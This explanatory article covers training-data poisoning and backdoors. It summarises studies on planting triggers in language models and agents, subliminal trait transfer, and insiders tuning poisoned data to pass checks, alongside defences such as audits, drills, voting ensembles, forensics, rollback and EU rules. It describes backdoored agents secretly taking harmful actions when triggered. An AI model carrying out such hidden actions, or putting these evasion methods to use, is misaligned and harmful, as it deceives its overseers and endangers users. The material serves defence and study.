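The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The clean text did not help, plausibly because it never contained the trigger and so gave the model no evidence against the planted reaction.

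Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two further settings. They resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They then fine-tuned two finished chat models. One of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo, needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to learn the switch to German with a success rate above 80%, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number needed did depend on the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example adjusts the model. In tests with 1,000 examples, it ranged from 20 at the highest rate to 90 at the lowest.

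Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. Continuing pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, did this slowly. Fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples reduced the success rate of an earlier backdoor almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate below 30%. But those examples trained the model against the exact behaviour the researchers had planted, and a developer who does not know about a backdoor cannot choose examples so well.

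The study, which Anthropic carried out with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, covers models of up to 13 billion parameters. Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complex behaviour, such as stealing data, in one of the much larger leading models.

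### Tests of the fixed number in 2026

Later experiments support the main finding but show that the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour. In 161 runs, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (*SilentCall*, 2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to take a hidden harmful action alongside its normal work. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data, but no run succeeded with fewer than 750, and success became common only from about 1,000.

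In one setting, the attack's success rate varied between 23% and 99.7% across four runs that differed only in their random seed, although their training statistics looked almost the same. If the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, the model often took the harmful action without the trigger, which makes the attack easier to notice.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) showed that a backdoor from pretraining can survive the realistic training that turns a model into a product, a question Souly and colleagues had left open. Hu, Hu and colleagues trained three models on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test request that contained the trigger. In the strongest version of the attack, the largest model (4 billion parameters)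 took the planted action at least once for 92.7% of requests, and the smallest (600 million) did so for 13.1%. With a different kind of trigger, even the largest model did so for only 10.5%.

The largest model still took the action occasionally when 0.0005% of its data was poisoned. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the earlier study. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment does not test whether the number of poisoned tokens or their share of the data matters.

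The share of corrupted data does matter for general sabotage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that language models got worse at predicting clean text as the corrupted share of their training data grew. A developer can therefore reduce general damage by adding clean data, but this probably won't remove a backdoor.

All these experiments used language models. Corrupting a fraud classifier may take more or fewer poisoned records, although Dahme's sound classifier failed after only 48 label changes.

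### Content that passes inspection

Data filters often judge a document's form, because checking whether its content is true takes much more work. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines tools that opponents of AI use to feed bad material to the programs that collect training data. One service supplies code with deliberate errors. The researchers found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of its samples, yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public filtering pipeline for code, compared with 95.0% of real code.

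Output from such tools has already reached public data. Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from three of these sources in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. One page was also in FineWeb, a published training dataset. They did not show that any of this material had changed a model.

An expert could find the errors in that code, but correct records that somebody has selected are harder to object to. Suppose a merchant reports every fraud above 500 dollars and leaves out the smaller ones. Each record is accurate and correctly labeled, but the classifier learns that small payments at this merchant are safe. Nobody can find the problem by checking the records one at a time, because the problem is the missing records.

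*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the effect of selected facts can spread. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on 600 requests to name bird species from a user called Michael, answered with real but outdated names from an 1838 book. When they later asked general questions under the name Michael, the model answered in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time. They then repeated the training with 20,000 additional requests from other users, answered with current names. The rate rose to 71.9% for Michael and stayed low for other names.

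So clean data can fail to dilute a planted effect, and can even strengthen it. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this happened because every request in the first dataset both asked for a bird and came from Michael, so the data did not establish which of the two called for old-fashioned language. Training tended to link the style to the bird task. The additional data included bird requests without the old style, which would have left Michael's name as the distinguishing feature.

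They found the same pattern in a small image classifier with mislabelled digits, so the effect is not limited to language models. Because of this effect, the payment company may see nothing wrong if it trains a trial model on the supplier's suspicious feed alone. It should train one model on the full dataset and another on the full dataset without that feed, then compare them.

### Subliminal learning

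In the bird experiment, a reader could at least notice the old names. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pass on a trait through data that appears to have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats.
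2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in the open model Qwen2.5-7B, but not when the teacher and student had started from different base models. Their mathematical explanation is that, under certain conditions, training a student to imitate any output of a teacher with the same initial parameters also moves the student's other behaviour towards the teacher's.

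Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists per dataset and consider the effect fragile. In one test, a student model that normally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers did so in 50.4% after training. The figure fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard opening instruction used in training. The effect also depended on how many parameters LoRA added. It vanished when they trained all the model's parameters, so they attribute it to LoRA.

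Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They produced the effect without LoRA in a 160-million-parameter model. They also found it between different base models, though it was much weaker. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the base models differed in both their initial parameters and the order of their training data, 19% of students did, with a median increase of 0.8 percentage points. A shared base model therefore seems to matter a great deal but not to be necessary.

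Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random ones in which each number appeared as often as it had in the originals. These still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in the small models, but only 5% to 36% in a family of larger ones. Part of the signal is therefore an ordinary statistical difference. A company could measure it if it had clean output from the same model for comparison, but it could not tell from the numbers that they concern cats.

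This matters to organisations that train models on text or labels from other models. Their provenance records for such data should include the model that produced it, the model's version and the instructions it was given.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that a planted effect survived 11 defences applied to the data, and they recommend auditing the trained model as well. Removing outliers is also unreliable because an attacker can adapt to the filter. Halder and colleagues cite Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), among others, on this problem.

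### Harmful changes by authorised people

An insider's change passes every hash, signature and log check if a colleague approves it, as happened with engineer 7 in the earlier example. Suppose a fraud analyst at the payment company proposes to relabel 40 disputed payments at a chain of petrol stations as legitimate, because customers there often forget what they bought. The reason is plausible, and a colleague approves the change. If the analyst's friend uses stolen cards at those stations, the company now trains its model on labels that protect the friend.

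Two-person approval helps only if the second person has information that the first did not supply. Here the colleague could have looked up the cardholders' complaints in the banks' records, which the analyst cannot edit. This check is useful whatever the analyst's motive, because an honest mistake would leave the same records.

Contractors can have similar access. Souly and colleagues note that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of such attacks less than that of attacks through the web.

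An insider may also know the thresholds and have a copy of the reference data. They can then run the company's checks at home on a poisoned batch and adjust the batch until it passes. The company can make this harder by giving a separate team its own reference sample and checks that the data engineers cannot read.

### Tracing and rechecking individual records

Recording the source of each record makes smaller changes detectable when the altered records share a source. Suppose all 250 altered records come from a merchant that supplies 500 of the week's 10,000 payments. They make up 2.5% of the batch but half of that merchant's records, so they can shift the distribution of a feature in the merchant's data by up to 0.5. The company compares the 500 records with 10,000 earlier ones from the same merchant. If it does this for 20 merchants and 20 features, the Bonferroni correction gives a threshold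 of about 0.10, which corresponds to 50 altered records instead of 260.

If the attacker spreads the 250 records evenly over all 20 merchants, grouping by merchant no longer helps, because each merchant's data again contains only 2.5% altered records. The company can group the records in other ways, for example by contractor or cleaning job. Each additional grouping adds tests and raises the thresholds slightly.

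An independent review can find false labels that no statistical test detects. Each week, someone who had no part in the labelling draws a random sample of records and checks their labels against bank disputes or other outside evidence. If a fraction e of the labels is false and the reviewer recognises every false one, the chance that a sample of r records contains at least one is

1 − (1 − e)^r

With 250 false labels in the batch, a sample of 100 records has a 92% chance of including at least one. With 25 false labels, the chance is only 22%, and the reviewer would need to check about 1,200 records to raise it to 95%. The company can use its reviewers' time better by sampling more heavily where an attacker has most to gain, such as payments relabelled from fraudulent to legitimate.

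The review does not help when a merchant sends records that are all correct but leaves others out. To catch this, the company has to compare what the merchant sent with a complete list from another source, such as the card network's record of all payments at that merchant.

### Auditing the trained model

The company can also look for the effect of poisoned records in the finished model, but ordinary performance tests are of little use for this. At the largest model size, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

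Pallakonda and colleagues tried four ways to detect the backdoor they had planted. The first, a monitor that examined each action before the agent carried it out, caught every harmful action and wrongly stopped 1.73% of legitimate ones. All the harmful actions used the same command, so the test does not show whether the monitor would catch harmful actions that used other commands. The second method made the model's choices more random, which sometimes brought out the hidden behaviour without the trigger. The third compared the model's parameters with those of a clean model trained in the same way, which only someone who knows the training method can do. The fourth compared the models' scores on alignment benchmarks, which test for undesirable behaviour, but could not distinguish poisoned models from clean ones.

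The payment company can run a simpler audit because its classifier trains in an hour. For each of its 20 sources, it trains a second classifier without that source and runs both classifiers on the same recent payments. Staff then inspect the payments on which the two disagree. If removing one source changes the results for a particular group of suspicious payments, staff know to investigate that source. Each audit takes 20 hours of computing, and some disagreements will be harmless, because removing an honest source also changes what the classifier learns.

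The comparison finds a backdoor only if the test payments include its trigger. If the trigger is an exact amount, the company can take an obviously suspicious payment and vary the amount from 1 cent to 1,000 dollars, which makes 100,000 test payments. A classifier that passes only the one for 73.19 dollars reveals the backdoor. If the trigger also depends on the hour, the company needs 2.4 million tests. A trigger that combines all 20 features, with ten possible values each, would require 10^20 tests, which is too many to run.

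### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) offers a guarantee that does not require anyone to recognise the poisoned records or guess the trigger. The company divides its training records into separate parts, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote on every payment. A record's part must depend only on that record, for example on a hash of its payment number, because otherwise one additional record could move others into different parts.

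Suppose the company trains 101 models, and 71 of them judge a payment fraudulent while 30 judge it legitimate. An attacker who adds or removes one training record affects only one part of the data, and so changes at most one vote. Each changed vote reduces the lead of 41 by at most 2. After 20 added or removed records, the vote is at worst 51 to 50, and the company still treats the payment as fraudulent. The 21st record could reverse the decision. In general, the number of added or removed records that the decision can withstand is half the lead, rounded down.

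An attacker who edits a record but keeps its payment number also affects only one part. If the rule used a hash of the whole record, the edit could move the record to another part and change two votes.

The guarantee is that a limited number of poisoned records cannot change the decision, but the decision may have been wrong even without them. It applies to each payment separately, so a payment decided by a close vote has little protection. It also covers backdoors that rely on poisoned training data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out.

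Even a unanimous vote of 101 models withstands only 50 poisoned records. To withstand 250, the company would need at least 501 models and a unanimous vote. Each model would then learn from about 2,000 payments, only 20 of them fraudulent if fraud makes up 1%, and would probably make many mistakes. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by using each record in several overlapping training sets.

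The company can also get more protection from 101 models by assigning records by cardholder. All of one person's payments then go to the same part, and the outcome of the 71 to 30 vote stays the same after any changes to the records of 20 cardholders, however many payments each made. A criminal who controls 50 accounts could still change the outcome.

For the payment company, training 101 small models takes about as much computation as training one large one, because each uses only about 1% of the data. Using them takes more, because every payment needs 101 predictions.

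The method is hardly practical for large language models. Souly and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens among 101 models would leave each with about 2.6 billion, which at 20 tokens per parameter is enough for a model of about 130 million parameters, a hundredth of the original size. To keep the original size and ratio, the developer would need about 26 trillion tokens and 101 times the computing power for training, and would have to run all 101 models for every answer. Free text also has no fixed set of labels, so the models would have to vote on each token. A developer could more realistically use voting for a small classifier within a larger system, such as one that decides which documents may enter the training data.

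## Testing the controls and recovering from bad data

The payment company might wait decades for a real attack to test its controls, so it runs drills. In each drill, someone makes a harmless change to a copy of the data, and the company records whether the controls catch it.

### Drills in an isolated copy

The company builds a copy of its training data pipeline with separate storage, accounts and signing keys. If a dataset version made for a drill gets into the live pipeline, the training job will reject it because it was signed with the wrong key. The company may not deploy any model trained in the copy. Unless the company generates artificial payments, the copy contains real cardholders' data and needs the same access rules as the original.

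| Change | Control that should respond | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Alter one amount in an approved batch file | Hash check | Before the next training run |
| Edit an old log entry and rebuild all later hashes | Comparison with the outside auditor's copy | At the next comparison |
| Move the label "latest" to an older dataset version | Version pinning: the job still loads the pinned version | At the next training run |
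| Write 50 marked records directly to the training store | Alert on the unapproved write, then reconciliation | Minutes, or before the next run |
| Put 50 marked records into a merchant's delivery | Probably none | Not applicable |
| Convert all distances from miles to kilometres | KS test in quarantine | The same day |
| Shift payment amounts by 0.005 in KS distance each week | Comparison with the fixed reference sample | About week 6 |

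The marked records are invented payments that carry a reserved merchant number in a field the statistical tests ignore. In a merchant's delivery, they make up 0.5% of the batch and should pass. Staff can then practise recovery by finding every dataset version that contains them and every trial model trained on them.

Staff can simulate the slow shift in an afternoon by replaying 20 past weekly batches in order, replacing 50 payments in the first, 100 in the second, and so on. They should also vary the size of the sudden changes. If they test each size ten times, the smallest one that the check catches at least nine times is a measured detection limit, which they can compare with the calculated limit of about 260 records.

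For each drill, someone outside the data team records whether a control caught the change, which one, how long it took and whether training stopped. If the hash check passes the file and reconciliation then catches the altered amount, the drill has exposed a broken hash check, even though training stopped.

The organiser also includes unchanged batches, because a check that raises an alarm every time would otherwise get a perfect score. Staff should not know the schedule. They treat every alarm as real until the organiser confirms that it was a drill, so that an intruder cannot pass off an attack as a drill.

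### What 60 detections out of 60 prove

If the controls miss a share m of changes and the drills are independent, the chance of catching the changes in all n drills is (1 − m)^n. With 60 drills and a miss rate of 4.9%, that chance is 5%. A higher miss rate would make catching all 60 even less likely, so the company can say with 95% confidence that its controls miss no more than about 5% of such changes. Dividing 3 by the number of drills gives nearly the same limit.

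| Drills, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If the controls miss one change in 60, the limit rises to 7.7%.

The figure applies only to the mix of changes the company tried. If the 60 drills cover six kinds of change with ten drills each, the limit for any one kind is 26%. Sixty edits to the same file by the same account amount to little more than one test, because a hash check gives the same answer each time. The organiser should vary the file, the account, the time and the route the change takes. Somebody who did not build the controls should design the drills, because the builders will tend to try the changes they already had in mind.

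### Evidence for an assessor

An outside assessor needs more than the company's own drill report. The assessor should pick the examples, since the company could otherwise prepare a few good ones, and ask for the following evidence:

- **One training run traced to its data.** The assessor chooses a past model, gets the manifest for its dataset version and recomputes the hashes of all 100 batch files. The record should also identify the code, the settings and the person who approved the release.
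- **A log proof.** The assessor gets an old hash or root from the outside auditor, chooses some log entries from before that date and checks that today's log still contains them unchanged.
- **Halts and overrides.** With a 5% weekly false alarm rate, a company has only a 7% chance of a full year without an alarm. If it reports none, the assessor should ask whether the checks ran.
- **People who can bypass each control.** The list covers everyone who can change a threshold, replace reference data, use a signing key, switch off logging or edit the checking program. It includes automated accounts and AI agents. The assessor compares it with the permissions in the live systems and looks for anyone who can defeat several controls alone.

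The assessor may also want to repeat the training run on machines that other people administer, in case an attacker controls the original ones. Retraining the payment company's classifier with repeatable settings should produce a model with the same hash. For most other models, hashes differ even between runs without tampering, so a mismatch does not prove tampering, as Cesarano and Monperrus conclude. The assessor can instead compare the two models' decisions on the same inputs.

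If the company buys data or a pretrained model, the assessor should ask what the supplier has tested. The NSA says suppliers should ideally describe their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that the methods work.

### Finding every affected version and model

Suppose the company discovers that contractor 31 labelled 300 fraudulent payments as legitimate in a batch that entered the training set 30 weeks ago. Staff preserve the evidence, suspend the contractor's access and stop training on the batch. They then search the manifests for the batch's hash and find it in the last 30 weekly versions, which the training records link to 30 models.

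A search by hash finds only exact copies, so staff also search by payment number in case a data scientist saved part of the batch in a spreadsheet, which would have a different hash. They check the reference data and the test sets too, because the same false labels there could make a bad model look accurate.

The search has to continue through the models, because faults can spread from one model to another. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of a distilled model, which learns from another model's answers and so inherits from both that model and its own dataset. At the payment company, the poisoned classifier may have passed other fraudulent payments, which the feedback loop then added to later batches with the label "legitimate". Deleting the original 300 records would leave these labels in place, so staff need to recheck payments that the affected models passed.

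In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse in the LAION-5B dataset and recommended withdrawing the models trained on it where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody could automate the withdrawals, because no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it.

Safronov and colleagues propose signed declarations, which would help because a company could find reused datasets by comparing hashes. They have not yet settled how finely a declaration should describe the parts of a dataset. A declaration that covers only the whole dataset cannot show whether a particular model learned from the bad part.

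### Rollback and retraining

Once the company knows which models are affected, it takes these steps:

1. Put all 30 dataset versions on the list of withdrawn versions.
2. Return to the last model from before the bad batch, together with the settings that belong to it.
3. Build a new dataset version with corrected labels or without the bad records, and send it through the normal checks and approvals.
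4. Train a new model from the beginning.
5. Test whether the unwanted behaviour has gone, then release the model.
6. Review the decisions that the affected models made.

AWS recommends keeping versions of both data and models so that a team can return quickly to a known good model. The team also needs to restore that model's settings, which may not work with other versions. For example, if the current fraud classifier blocks payments that score above 0.8 and the older one used 0.6, restoring the older model but leaving the threshold at 0.8 will let fraud through. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a company using another provider's model over the internet may be unable to go back, because the provider may have stopped offering the earlier version.

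The restored model's training data also has no examples of fraud methods that appeared in the past 30 weeks. The payment company can tolerate this because retraining takes an hour and it needs the old model only until the corrected data is ready. Retraining a large language model could take months.

The fourth step restarts training from the beginning because continuing from the poisoned model may preserve what it learned from the bad data. NSA suggests adding clean data so that a model in training "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. But in experiments, 250 documents planted a backdoor regardless of the amount of clean text, which is a strong reason not to rely on this method.

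To test whether a new model still has a known backdoor, staff take 300 obviously suspicious payments and set each amount to the trigger, 73.19 dollars. They first run the test on the poisoned model to confirm that it can reveal the backdoor. If the new model then marks all 300 payments as fraudulent, it probably lets through no more than 1% of such payments. This result doesn't show whether the model responds to other triggers.

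AWS also advises comparing each new model with earlier ones on the same tests and looking for unexpected drops in particular areas. The comparison needs an earlier model that wasn't trained on the bad data, because two models with the same backdoor will produce similar results.

For the last step, the company needs a record of which model classified each payment. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend labelling every output with the versions of the model and other components that produced it. Staff can then run the corrected classifier on payments that the 30 affected models passed and review those where the result changes.

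### Dating the last trusted version

Gradual manipulation has no obvious start date, unlike the mislabelled batch, whose arrival date is known. In the earlier example, a criminal's purchases moved the payment amounts by 0.005 in KS distance each week, and the alarm went off in about week 6. Two unaltered samples typically differ by 0.012, so the first two weeks look normal even in hindsight. If the company goes back only to the week before the alarm, it will keep five altered batches with 750 planted records.

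On a cumulative-sum chart, the last week in which the running total was zero is a rough estimate of when the manipulation began. Random variation can make that date too early or too late, and the estimate is less accurate when the manipulation is slower. A shift of 0.001 a week takes 12 weeks to equal the typical difference between two clean samples, and about half a year to reach the alarm threshold.

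The criminal's first purchases may also have been ordinary. They became part of an attack only because of the purchases that followed, so inspecting them one by one may not reveal where the attack started.

The company could choose a very early date to be safe, but this would remove a lot of honest data. If the manipulation lasted 20 weeks, discarding all 20 batches would remove 200,000 records, of which only 10,500 were planted. It would be better to identify the accounts and merchants behind the shift and remove their records from every batch. The date the first of these accounts opened also gives a starting point that does not depend on the statistics. Before relying on any reference sample, staff should check that the company did not renew it after that date.

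If staff cannot identify the source of the bad data, they can train models on several earlier versions of the dataset and look for the first that produces the unwanted behaviour. This requires a test that reveals the behaviour and enough stored versions. If the attack began before the oldest stored version, there is no clean version to restore.

### Tracing misbehaviour to training records

Sometimes the company knows that a model behaves badly but not which records caused it. The most direct method is to remove one record, retrain and see whether the behaviour changes, then repeat this for every other record. With 1,000,000 records and an hour per training run, this would take about 114 years. It could also fail to find the cause, because if 250 records created a backdoor, the remaining 249 could be enough to preserve it when any one is removed.

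Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, dealt with both problems by examining groups. Their method starts from an observed error, such as a stolen-card payment that the classifier passed. It then works in three steps:

1. A program groups the training records by how they affect the model's parameters.
2. It makes the model approximately forget one group and checks whether this weakens the error.
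3. It discards groups that appear to have played no part, divides the rest more finely and repeats the process.

The researchers tested six kinds of poisoning on image and malware classifiers. More than 98% of the records the method identified were poisoned, and it found nearly 97% of the poisoned records. At that rate, it would miss about eight of 250 poisoned records. The investigator needs the full training data and at least one example of the error, so the method cannot find a backdoor that nobody has used yet.

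Language models have far more training data, so researchers mostly estimate each text's influence from how it would adjust the model's parameters. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues did this in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) for a model with 8 billion parameters and more than 160 billion tokens of training text. Their method was better than ordinary keyword search at finding passages that influenced the model's answer, but keyword search was still better at finding passages that stated a given fact. The influential passages often did not contain the fact.

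An investigator who looks only for texts that resemble the bad output could therefore miss the cause. An influence score is also an estimate, so before blaming a supplier, the company should remove the suspected records, retrain and confirm that the behaviour disappears.

### Removing data's influence without full retraining

Machine unlearning aims to remove the effect of particular training records from a finished model with less computation than retraining it. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) proposed an exact method that, like the voting defence, trains a separate model on each part of the data. To remove a record, they retrain only the model that learned from it, starting from a checkpoint saved before the record was used. This was 4.6 and 2.5 times as fast as full retraining on two simple tasks, and 1.4 times as fast on a harder image task.

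The method avoids less retraining when more of the datasets contain bad records. If the payment company used 101 models and 250 poisoned records were spread at random among their datasets, about 93 of the models would need retraining. The method avoids the most retraining when all the bad records come from one source and the company has kept that source's records together.

Approximate methods adjust the finished model directly, which is faster but does not guarantee that the bad data's influence is gone. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested several of these methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of several types of poisoning attack, even with a generous computing budget. Some had done well in earlier evaluations that did not involve poisoning, so a company should not accept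 those results as evidence that a method can repair a poisoned model.

Full retraining can also fail if the developer has identified only some of the manipulated records. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) found that most methods, including retraining without the identified records, worked only if the developer had found most of the bad data. One approximate method had limited success when the developer had found only a small portion.

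Retraining is inexpensive for the payment company, so unlearning offers it little benefit. A developer of a large language model has a stronger reason to try unlearning, but should treat the resulting model as suspect until it passes tests with the known trigger.

### Legal requirements and voluntary standards

The EU's AI Act imposes the most direct legal duties on training data, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that judge people's creditworthiness. The Act makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so the payment company's classifier would probably not count as high-risk. If the company used the same pipeline for a credit model, these duties would apply.

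According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, an online edition of the amended law, developers must have suitable practices for data collection, origin, labelling and cleaning. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. A provenance record would help a company meet these duties. Article 10 does not mention hashes, fixed versions or automatic halts.

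The European Commission's *Article 15*, part of the EU AI Act, requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning. A company that can detect poisoning but has no recovery plan may therefore fail to comply. The article also requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to address feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs. The copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows that the July 2026 amendments left the poisoning clause unchanged.

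Those amendments postponed the duties. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

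One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. If a developer follows a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that the system meets the corresponding legal requirements. The European Commission requested standards on dataset quality, logging and cybersecurity, among other subjects, according to its *General FAQ*. After two missed deadlines, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted emergency measures to finish the key standards by the end of 2026.

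The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard, on quality management; the others are still in development. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards portal, lists prEN 18284 as the project on dataset quality, and its newer list includes prEN 18229-1 on logging and prEN 18282 on cybersecurity. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, published the cybersecurity draft in May and took comments until 15 July. According to DIN, the draft is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure achieves its goal. Until the final version is published, a company can use the draft for planning but cannot rely on it for legal protection.

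The other main documents are voluntary unless a contract or another law makes them binding. NSA recommends aborting training after a failed certificate check, and NIST's 2025 catalogue of attacks provides terms and possible defences. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how organisations manage AI, and auditors can certify a company against it. EN 304 223, a baseline AI security standard from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, requires developers who follow it to document where they obtained public training data, because they may discover poisoning only after training.
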